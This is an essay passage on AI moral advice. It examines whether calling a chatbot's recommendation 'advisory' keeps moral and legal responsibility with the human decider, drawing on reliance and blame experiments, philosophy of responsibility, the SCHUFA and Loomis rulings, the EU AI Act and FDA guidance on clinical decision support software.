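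More explicit statements of uncertainty can also mislead when the advice is moral. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a version of AI advice that highlighted uncertain passages, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. This might help a reader find a doubtful date or dosage, but in moral advice the probabilities show how predictable the wording was. A model that recommended withdrawal in nearly every such case would appear certain, however open the question was.

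Advice can also be persuasive because it appeals to the reader's values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a person's values from agreement with the decision those values seemed to favor. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisers:

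- one recommended the option that the participant's values favored, and argued from those values;
- one recommended the same option but argued from a competing value;
- one argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the last adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched them in both respects and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative perspective that starts from what they care about. That would be encouraging, because it would mean people want more than confirmation from an adviser.

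But there is a simpler explanation. Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so people who liked that option were split between two advisers, while people who liked the other had only one. If participants had ignored the reasons and 60% had preferred the option with two advisers, the expected result would be 30%, 30% and 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. A questionnaire about general values can't establish what someone would do in a particular dilemma, so it wouldn't be surprising if 40% preferred the option that their scores didn't predict. The researchers had also written a reply that used the competing value to argue for the opposite option, and showing it to participants would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

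The clearest comparison is between the two advisers that made the same recommendation. Participants chose them about equally often, even though only one had argued from the participants' values, so the advisers' reasons seem to have made little difference to the choice.

For every dilemma in the study, the researchers could use a language model to write a confident case for either option from the same value. Caring about a friend could mean going to her birthday party, or staying home to avoid overextending oneself and straining the friendship. A chatbot could likewise appeal to the wife's belief in loyalty to advise either continuing her husband's treatment or letting him go. She might recognize herself in either answer and conclude that it was the one she had been looking for.

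Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, so their results can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. They found that people were more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about consulting one. Participants rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing one to consult on a new task, and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them on the same tasks. Many people evidently see asking for advice as a way to keep control, which is reasonable provided that the advice doesn't determine what they do.

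### Whether a warning or an advisory notice reduces reliance

The most relevant test of a written warning concerns a rule for criminal courts. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows machine predictions about defendants only if the predictions come with a series of warnings about their limitations. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested those warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, using 50 past cases and 878 Americans with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Simpler language made no difference, and neither did telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate.

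The researchers eventually got participants to rely less on the advice by combining feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. But participants then rejected the advice more often when it was closer to the truth. A general warning about a machine doesn't identify which of its answers are wrong, so even people who take it seriously may reject accurate ones.

Chatbot disclaimers have the same weakness, and people see them constantly. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which attached an identical disclaimer to every piece of advice, predicts that such notices work best on new users or in short interactions. A physician who uses a chatbot every day is not a new user and is unlikely to read the notice again. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people about short texts with disclaimers such as "not medical advice" in various positions, or with none. The position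 had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. They also reported almost as much influence with no disclaimer (3.12 on a five-point scale) as with a banner at the top (3.26), so their answers are probably poor evidence of what disclaimers do. One respondent said that a disclaimer had increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

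These notices warned about errors or said that the advice was not professional advice. None told people that the advice was only advisory, meaning that the decision was theirs to make. No published experiment appears to have given people the same advice with and without a statement such as "the final decision is yours" and compared how often they followed it. So nobody has shown that an advisory notice reduces reliance, on moral questions or any others. The experiment would be cheap to run, and the trolley and laptop studies already provide the materials.

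The result is hard to predict. Unlike a warning about errors, a reminder of who decides gives the reader no reason to discount the advice. It could even make the advice easier to accept by removing any sense of pressure. That may be part of why one of the ethicists Schupmann interviewed begins by assuring physicians that the decision is theirs. But Bengio and colleagues note that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. If the reminder made the physician think about having to justify the decision to the man's wife, she might call the family doctor after all.

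## Does the advisory label keep responsibility with the decider?

Both Liu and colleagues, writing about AI, and Gasparetto and colleagues, writing about ethics consultants, hold that people who receive moral advice remain responsible for what they do with it. The reasoning is short:

1. Advisory status leaves the decider free to decide otherwise.
2. Whoever is free to decide otherwise is fully responsible for the decision.
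3. So the advisory label keeps responsibility with the decider.

The conclusion follows only if "free" means the same thing in both premises. It is also unclear what the label would protect if the argument worked.

### Staying responsible and avoiding blame

A hospital that says the advisory label protects responsibility could mean that the physician remains responsible for the ventilator decision, because the consultant only advised her. It could also mean that she is safe from blame, because she asked the ethics service and did what it recommended. These claims conflict, because if she is fully responsible for withdrawing the ventilator and withdrawal was wrong, the recommendation doesn't excuse her, though it may show that she took some care. Annas, who accused committees of providing "ethical cover", objected to using advice to avoid blame, and the argument that the physician remains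 responsible doesn't support using it that way.

"Responsibility" also has several senses. Suppose the physician believed the chatbot's false claim about stroke recovery and repeated it to the wife, who agreed to withdrawal, and the man died.

- **Causal responsibility:** the physician's order was one cause of his death. The wife's consent and the chatbot's false claim were others.
- **Answerability:** the wife can rightly ask the physician to give her reasons.
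- **Blameworthiness:** the physician deserves criticism if she should have checked the claim, and little or none if she had no way to.
- **Legal liability:** a court might order the physician or the hospital to pay compensation, under tests of its own.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who isn't to blame for running over a child. Kiener thinks the child's parents may still demand an account from the driver, and that he would wrong them by replying that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every precaution. He acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognize this kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds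 that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's.

By Kiener's standard, the physician is clearly answerable, since her order contributed to the death and she has a duty to protect her patients. But she would be just as answerable if the hospital had forced her to follow the chatbot. The advisory label affects her answer to the wife, since she can't say the hospital required her to follow it.

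### Whether the decider is free to refuse

The first premise is true if "free" means "permitted". Whether the physician is free in a way that matters for responsibility depends on her circumstances. Constantinescu and colleagues (2022) offer a test that helps here. Drawing on Aristotle, they list four conditions for moral responsibility:

- the person causes the outcome through something she does or fails to do, and controls;
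- she acts without coercion;
- she knows the relevant facts of the situation;
- she is able to evaluate what she is doing in moral terms.

The test is meant mainly for AI advisors, but also for people. An adult who normally meets all four conditions may fall short on a particular occasion, and is then less responsible.

Whether the physician was coerced depends on how hard it was to dissent. Aristotle excused people who act under pressure only if the pressure was more than a human being could resist, and having to write a paragraph in the chart is not that kind of pressure. The physician who complied against his own judgement therefore remains responsible, although his fear of the hospital's lawyers makes him easier to forgive.

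Rejecting advice can count against the decider, however, even when the adviser is a machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Americans rated the standard dose at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and at 5.03 when it had not. They rated the unusual dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it, and at 4.74 when it had not. Each treatment therefore seemed about 0.4 points less reasonable when the doctor had gone against the AI. The German averages differed in the same direction, though some of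 the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The penalty for disagreeing with an AI can also depend on the direction of the disagreement. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online experiment about a screening scan, only 47.9% of participants followed a radiologist who saw less cause for concern than the AI. Between 63% and 65% followed a radiologist who agreed with the AI, who saw more cause for concern, or who worked without AI. People seem to penalize disagreement that looks incautious. In the ventilator case, the wife and the daughter would disagree about which choice was cautious.

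Lack of time and lack of means to check are more serious problems for the first premise. A physician between two emergencies may be able to think about the man's remarks and his wife's wishes, but not in the four minutes she has. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category, which determines how urgently a casualty gets treatment. He is permitted to reject the category, but he has no way of checking it, so he could reject it only at random. The wife may be in the same position when she hears a prognosis that she can't assess.

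One reply is that the physician chose to put herself in this position. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends human responsibility for autonomous weapons on these grounds. A commander may be unable to predict what the weapon will do, but he chose to activate it, and nothing would have happened if he hadn't. Similarly, nobody made the physician ask a chatbot. This reply is good if she could have waited until morning or phoned a colleague, but poor if the order couldn't wait or the hospital had built the system into its records so that advice appeared without her asking. And the fact that nothing would have happened without her shows only that she was a cause, which could also be said of the engineers who trained the model and the manager who bought it.

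So the argument uses "free" in two senses. The first premise is true because the label permits the decider to refuse. The second premise is plausible only if she can also tell whether she ought to refuse, and a label can't give her that ability.

### A decider who never thinks of refusing

Suppose instead that the physician has a quiet evening, a neurologist on call and a head of unit who welcomes disagreement. She reads the chatbot's recommendation, writes the order and moves on to her next patient. She could easily have refused, but she never considered it.

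The second premise is right about whether others may blame her. She treated a decision about a man's life as paperwork. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided", and the wife would have good reason to reject that excuse.

But a hospital puts a human in charge to weigh the case as well as to take the blame. The physician can still be blamed here, but she didn't exercise the judgement that was supposed to justify leaving the choice to her. She formed no view about how much the man's remarks should count against his wife's wishes. If the wife asks for reasons, the physician can say only that the chatbot recommended it.

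Constantinescu and colleagues' fourth condition shows how easy this is to overlook. In their summary of Aristotle, a responsible person acts on the basis of deliberation, but their modern restatement requires only the capacity to evaluate one's action morally. The physician has that capacity and didn't use it, so she meets the modern condition but not the original. The modern version seems better for assigning blame, because otherwise people could escape blame by not thinking. But the original is a better test of whether the hospital got what it wanted from her.

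The second premise also gives too much importance to the freedom to refuse. Kiener discusses a type of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. A neuroscientist stands ready to interfere with a man's brain if he shows any sign of not doing a certain act, but the man does it for his own reasons and the neuroscientist never intervenes. The man couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Philosophers still argue about these cases, but something similar could realistically happen in a hospital that obliges physicians to follow its ethics committee. A physician there could study a case for days and resolve to withdraw the ventilator before the committee rules the same way. She wasn't permitted to do anything else, but she can explain and defend the decision far better than the physician who had complete freedom and never used it.

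### Whether anyone else is responsible

Even if the decider is fully responsible, the advisor might be responsible too. Constantinescu and colleagues deny that an AI advisor can be responsible. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which Adam must decide whether his father Zack, who is in a coma and left no instructions, should be treated. With treatment, Zack may live another ten years with a poor quality of life. Without it, he will die, but his organs will save three people. Adam consults an AI moral advisor and does what it suggests.

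According to Constantinescu and colleagues, the advisor fails all four conditions. It doesn't initiate anything, because Adam decides to consult it and gives or withholds consent. It isn't free, because its training data and users' preferences constrain what it can recommend. It depends on what Adam tells it, and lacks the personal history that would help a human adviser ask the right questions. Finally, they think moral deliberation takes practical wisdom, which comes only from experience. They conclude that the user is fully responsible and should treat the advisor as a way to understand the situation better. Two of the same philosophers had earlier reached a similar conclusion about business. In *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021) argued that managers shouldn't use such advisors to offload moral responsibility, and that companies still need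 human ethics officers.

Some of these points are weaker than they were in 2022. Constantinescu and colleagues had in mind an app that applies preferences its user has entered, whereas a current chatbot can ask Adam whether his father ever talked about organ donation. They also compare an AI advisor to someone who votes for a candidate under threat of death. That comparison seems strained, because training shapes what a chatbot recommends in roughly the way upbringing shapes what a person does. Still, they may well be right that the advisor bears no responsibility.

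It wouldn't follow that Adam bears all of it. The argument rules out one candidate, and Constantinescu and colleagues expressly set aside the question of how to assign responsibility among the humans. Perhaps some of it disappears. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* relays a distinction by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci between four types. In the ventilator case, they might look like this:

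- Nobody deserves blame for the false claim about strokes, because the developer tested the chatbot carefully and the physician had good grounds to trust it (a culpability gap).
- Nobody can explain to the wife why the chatbot made the claim (a moral accountability gap).
- Nobody can explain it to a public inquiry either (a public accountability gap).
- Nobody was in a position to catch the mistake before it did harm (an active responsibility gap).

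An advisory label doesn't close any of these gaps. It identifies the physician as the person to ask, but it doesn't help her explain the claim or catch it.

Kiener thinks there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little. If engineers, testers, regulators and users all contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against, they are all answerable for it. He relies on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death.

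This weakens the argument for the label even if both premises are true. The physician could be fully responsible for withdrawing the ventilator, and the company that released a chatbot that was wrong about strokes could be answerable for the same death. But if she had already decided to withdraw it before reading the chatbot's answer, the recommendation contributed nothing, and on Kiener's account the company would not be answerable. The company's answerability depends on whether the advice influenced her decision, and the label doesn't change whether it did.

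A long list of answerable people may be of little use to the wife, who knows the physician's name but not the engineers' names. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. They can dodge it just as easily by blaming the user, and a notice about who makes the final decision encourages this. With an ethics consultant, the wife can ask for a defense of the recommendation and expect an answer from the person who made it.

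### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the water level directly, and the operators, facing many alarms at once, inferred that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish argues that the focus on the operators drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and from managers who had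 let a known problem with clogged filters continue, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to medical AI. When a chatbot recommends a medicine that endangers the patient, the blame goes to the nurse whose job is now to catch such mistakes, while the provider disclaims downstream harms. Some physicians already expect this. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusts the machine and loses a patient to suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

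The comparison with Three Mile Island fits some users of AI moral advice better than others. The physician with a quiet evening and a neurologist on call had far more control than the plant's operators, and she can rightly be blamed. The physician between two emergencies is more like the operators, especially if her hospital introduced the chatbot to save staff time and relies on her to catch its errors. The advisory label is the same in both cases, so no one can use it to determine which physician deserves the blame.

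Defenders of the label can reply that clearly assigning responsibility makes people careful. The link Bengio and colleagues noted between accountability and automation bias gives this reply some support. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, similarly suggest that people may be less inclined to use AI as an excuse for selfishness if they realize that others will punish them anyway.

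However, the threat of blame makes people careful only about what they can control. A physician who can't check a recommendation will still want to protect herself, and the results from Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that following the AI is often safest. The physicians in the interview study were also wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with it. Holding the decider responsible could therefore make her defer more when she has no good way to judge the advice. The defence also gives no reason to hold only her responsible, since a company that expects to answer for its chatbot's errors has a reason to be careful too.

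### How people assign blame

Leib and colleagues tested whether advice shields people who follow it. Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that favored one of the options. Another 633 Americans then learned what advice the deciders had received and what they chose, and could spend up to 20 of their own points to take money away from the deciders.

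They spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice that nobody had advised, 4.3 points if the decider had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 points if the decider had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment didn't depend on whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, although every decider had been free to ignore it. People evidently don't accept the second premise in its strict form, or at least don't punish as if they did.

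The same participants also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, all the decider's, to 100, all the adviser's. When a decider had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so participants held the decider mostly responsible either way. Leib and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and a gap of two points may be too small to affect punishment. Participants also couldn't punish the adviser. The scale treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, a view Zimmerman rejects, so nobody could answer that both were fully responsible.

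Other experiments seem to disagree about whether AI makes people look more or less responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI warning system had been active. The driver's rating fell by 28 points on a 200-point scale and the AI's rose by 47. When the driver avoided the crash, the AI's rating rose by 137, so it received more credit than blame. Participants still described the AI as a tool, but they assigned no extra responsibility to a warning system without AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on people's responsibility in four experiments about mistakes in a bank's loan department. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI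 than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human.

The two findings are compatible, because Longin and colleagues compared an active AI with an inactive one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. Some of the blame may shift from the person using an AI to the AI, but less than would shift to another person. The slightly greater shift to human advisers in the experiment by Leib and colleagues fits this pattern. So a physician who follows a chatbot might get a little less sympathy than one who follows an ethics consultant, though none of these studies involved a moral dilemma in a hospital.

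Blame also depends on who carries out the act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, which the other decided to do by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, whether human or AI. A recommendation to withdraw a ventilator is much more specific than an instruction to make money, so an adviser might receive more blame than this result suggests.

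People also seem to care whether someone could have prevented the harm. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), participants identified mushrooms with an AI app and then read about a person who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. How much they blamed each party depended on how far they thought that party had a duty to prevent the poisoning and was able to. This resembles the view that permission to refuse matters little without the means to judge when to refuse.

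In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a delivery drone in ten short videos. Whenever the drone got into trouble, participants had seven seconds to choose an action. Some could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI had blocked all but four, two or one as unsafe. People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those in the other three groups, which didn't differ significantly.

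The people offered one action could also reject it, but they did so only about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Of all the groups, this one most resembles a decider who receives one piece of advice and a reminder that she needn't take it. Its members felt less responsible than the others, even though they were allowed to refuse.

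Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible when they had a meaningful choice. But in the last video, every available action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted all participants to experience one. The questions about responsibility came afterwards, so unless participants were thinking of earlier crashes, those with several options felt responsible for an accident they couldn't have prevented. The appearance of a choice may therefore be enough to make people feel responsible. If so, a chatbot could make the physician feel more responsible by listing a second option she would never pick, without giving her any more control over what happens to the patient.

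### What survives of the argument

A more modest version of the argument avoids most of these objections:

1. Advisory status permits the decider to refuse.
2. Someone who may refuse, and who has the time and the means to judge whether she should, is answerable for the decision and blameworthy if she makes it carelessly.
3. So a decider in that position can't pass her responsibility to the adviser by following the advice.

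This allows the developer or the consultant to be responsible too, and it doesn't imply that the decider exercised any judgement. It also makes her responsibility depend mostly on things outside the label, such as whether a neurologist answers the phone at night and whether anyone has explained the prognosis to the wife in words she understands.

The advisory label removes the excuse that the decider was under orders. That counts against the physician who withdrew the ventilator while believing it was a mistake, because he could have refused and accepted the consequences. The physician between two emergencies has a different excuse, which is that she couldn't tell whether the advice was good, and knowing she was allowed to ignore it doesn't help her.

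## How law treats a recommendation that decides in practice

Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with influential recommendations in the form of credit scores, predictions of reoffending and medical software. The people who wrote the resulting rules did not have moral advice in mind, but they had to say when a recommendation that someone is free to reject counts as more than advice, and they gave different answers.

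### A credit score that counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

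That reply mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the only decision was the lender's refusal, SCHUFA had made no decision and owed OQ no further explanation.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and the credit agency SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also had a significant effect on the applicant, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Since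 the score itself counts as the decision, it does not matter that a bank employee signed the refusal.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, while the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The wife in the ventilator case could get the same two answers from a chatbot's developer and her husband's physician.

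A decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of how lenders behave from the German court. So it didn't have to decide how much reliance is enough or how to prove it. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often banks' decisions agree with low scores, but banks might have rejected some of those applicants anyway for having no job or too many debts. But an applicant can't find out what a bank would have done without the score, so a rule requiring her to prove it would protect almost nobody.

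### A risk score that a judge may consider

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors thought he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. It also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge cited the scores anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five of supervision.

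The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must carry written warnings that:

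- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores describe groups rather than individuals;
- some studies suggest that the scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The judge in Loomis's case hadn't seen most of these warnings. The court upheld the sentence partly because he said afterwards that it would have been exactly the same without the scores. He may have been right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge hadn't mentioned COMPAS. But many participants in the trolley experiment also said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and they were apparently wrong.

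The requirement to give independent reasons ensures that the sentence can be justified without the score, but the score may still have determined the sentence. A physician who had meant to continue ventilation could follow a chatbot's recommendation to withdraw it, then list several good reasons for withdrawal that have nothing to do with the chatbot. She would satisfy the Wisconsin rule even if she would have listed equally good reasons for continuing it.

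Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately because the main opinion sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may weigh a score along with everything else but may not depend on it. This resembles the difference between treating advice as evidence and letting it replace one's own judgement, and people can't easily tell from the sentence a judge imposes which the judge did.

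A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objects that the warnings encourage skepticism without telling a judge how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about racial bias doesn't learn how serious the bias is, and can't work it out because the method is a trade secret. The comment adds that official enthusiasm for these tools pushes judges to use them, and that any number, even a poor one, tends to pull later estimates towards it (anchoring). It favors stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret.

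Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment later supported this objection, as the court's warnings didn't change people's bail decisions. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly predicted that, other things being equal, a defendant with a high score will be much less likely to get the minimum sentence, whatever the court says about determinative factors. However, Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments, so some may already give the scores little weight. A warning without guidance on how much weight the scores should get is unlikely to make judges more consistent.

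The two courts applied different law, but their standards are similar. In the European case the score had a "determining role", and in Wisconsin a score must not be "determinative". The courts differed more in the evidence they relied on. The European court looked at how banks generally responded to low scores, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted one judge's account of his own reasoning. The European approach seems better at detecting when a recommendation decides in practice, because it doesn't depend on people knowing what influenced them.

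### Material influence and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, and systems with a listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment, education, essential services and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). To qualify, the system must not profile people and must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment.

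The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would mostly prevent companies from claiming an exemption by arguing that their systems only prepare for a human decision. Requiring a human to be involved isn't enough. If a system is meant to produce a specific recommendation about a case, the Commission considers its role decisive rather than preparatory. A system that finds the relevant legal provisions could still be exempt. By that standard, a chatbot would be doing preparatory work if it located the hospital's policy on surrogates, but not if it recommended withdrawing the ventilator.

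The European Commission says in draft guidelines from May 2026 that a company can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk class by excluding certain uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's approach is practical because it does not require evidence that anyone follows the recommendation. Companies must classify a system before they sell it, when there may be no record of how people use it. But the approach would also treat a recommendation as decisive even if everyone ignored it.

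Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of, particularly when the system gives recommendations for humans to act on.

Article 14 lets the overseer disregard the output, as the advisory label does, but improves on the label by also requiring that she can understand the output. Its provision on automation bias is less reassuring, because faulty advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. Good design also can't give a physician more time when she has only four minutes between two emergencies.

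None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026. Duties for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

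The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them in its current version, dated January 29. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information of the kind found in patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

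For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. Makers can use other methods that also allow independent review, and some may need to test whether real users can follow the explanation.

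Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason, and says it increases when action is urgent. According to The National Law Review, earlier guidance had treated urgency mainly as a problem under the third criterion, which concerns whether the software only makes recommendations. The new position makes more sense, because a physician who has to act urgently still receives a recommendation but doesn't have time to check it.

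Under the third criterion, the FDA generally expects software to offer options, and says that software giving a specific output or directive fails. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the ventilator case, both continuing and withdrawing may be appropriate, so a tool that recommended only withdrawal would probably not qualify for this exception. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has similarly cautioned human consultants.

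### Four tests applied to one hospital

Suppose a hospital builds an AI moral advisor into its patient records. A physician enters the facts of a case and receives one recommendation, a few paragraphs of reasons, and a statement that the decision is hers. Over a year, physicians use it in 100 cases and record their own view before reading the advice. In 70 cases their view already matches the advice, and they follow it in all 70. They also follow it in 22 of the other 30, for a total of 92.

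These rules come from different legal systems, and no real hospital would face them all. But the ideas behind them can be compared.

| Test | What it asks | Result for this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Who is entitled to decide? | The physician decides in every case |
| Strong reliance | Do people nearly always act on the recommendation? | Probably yes at 92%, but less clearly if only changed decisions count |
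| Material influence | Does the system recommend something specific in the case? | Yes, however often physicians follow it |
| Reviewable basis | Can the physician check what the recommendation rests on? | Partly, if she has time |

SCHUFA appealed to formal power when it said that its customers made the decisions. The test of formal power properly separates this hospital's advisor from an Israeli committee whose approval a doctor needs before forcing treatment on someone, and from a Texas committee whose agreement ends a family's power to insist on treatment. But the test would give the same result if all 100 physicians had followed the advice without reading the reasons.

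When assessing strong reliance, a court might well treat 92% agreement as "almost all cases". The hospital could reply that most of those physicians had already reached the same conclusion, and that the advice changed only 22 decisions. But physicians had initially disagreed with the advice in only 30 cases, and those 22 were among them. A court that looked only at the agreement rate couldn't distinguish this hospital from one where the advice had changed almost no decisions.

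If the recommendation did count as an automated decision under the GDPR, the hospital would also face stricter rules because the decision uses health data. It would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The man on the ventilator can't consent, and it is unclear whether his wife could consent for him.

Material influence is the easiest of the four to establish, since the advisor recommends a specific course of action. Under the AI Act, however, it matters only if the system is on the Act's high-risk list. The list covers eligibility for essential public services and the dispatch of emergency services, so it might include an advisor that a public hospital used to decide who gets intensive care. It doesn't obviously include advice about withdrawing a ventilator from someone already receiving care. The advisor could also be high-risk as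 a medical device, and the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply to that classification. If the advisor were neither on the list nor a high-risk medical device, Article 14 would not apply, however strongly it influenced decisions.

Whether the physician can review the basis of the recommendation depends on what counts as the basis. The physician can ask the daughter about her father's remarks and ask a neurologist about the prognosis, but no validation study can show how often the advisor's moral conclusions are right. The advisor's maker might answer that the basis of a moral recommendation is the argument shown on the screen. That would be a good answer if the argument had produced the recommendation. But language models can write a confident case for either option from the same value, as Park and colleagues' materials showed. The physician may therefore be reviewing a justification when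 the model could just as easily have written one for the opposite conclusion.

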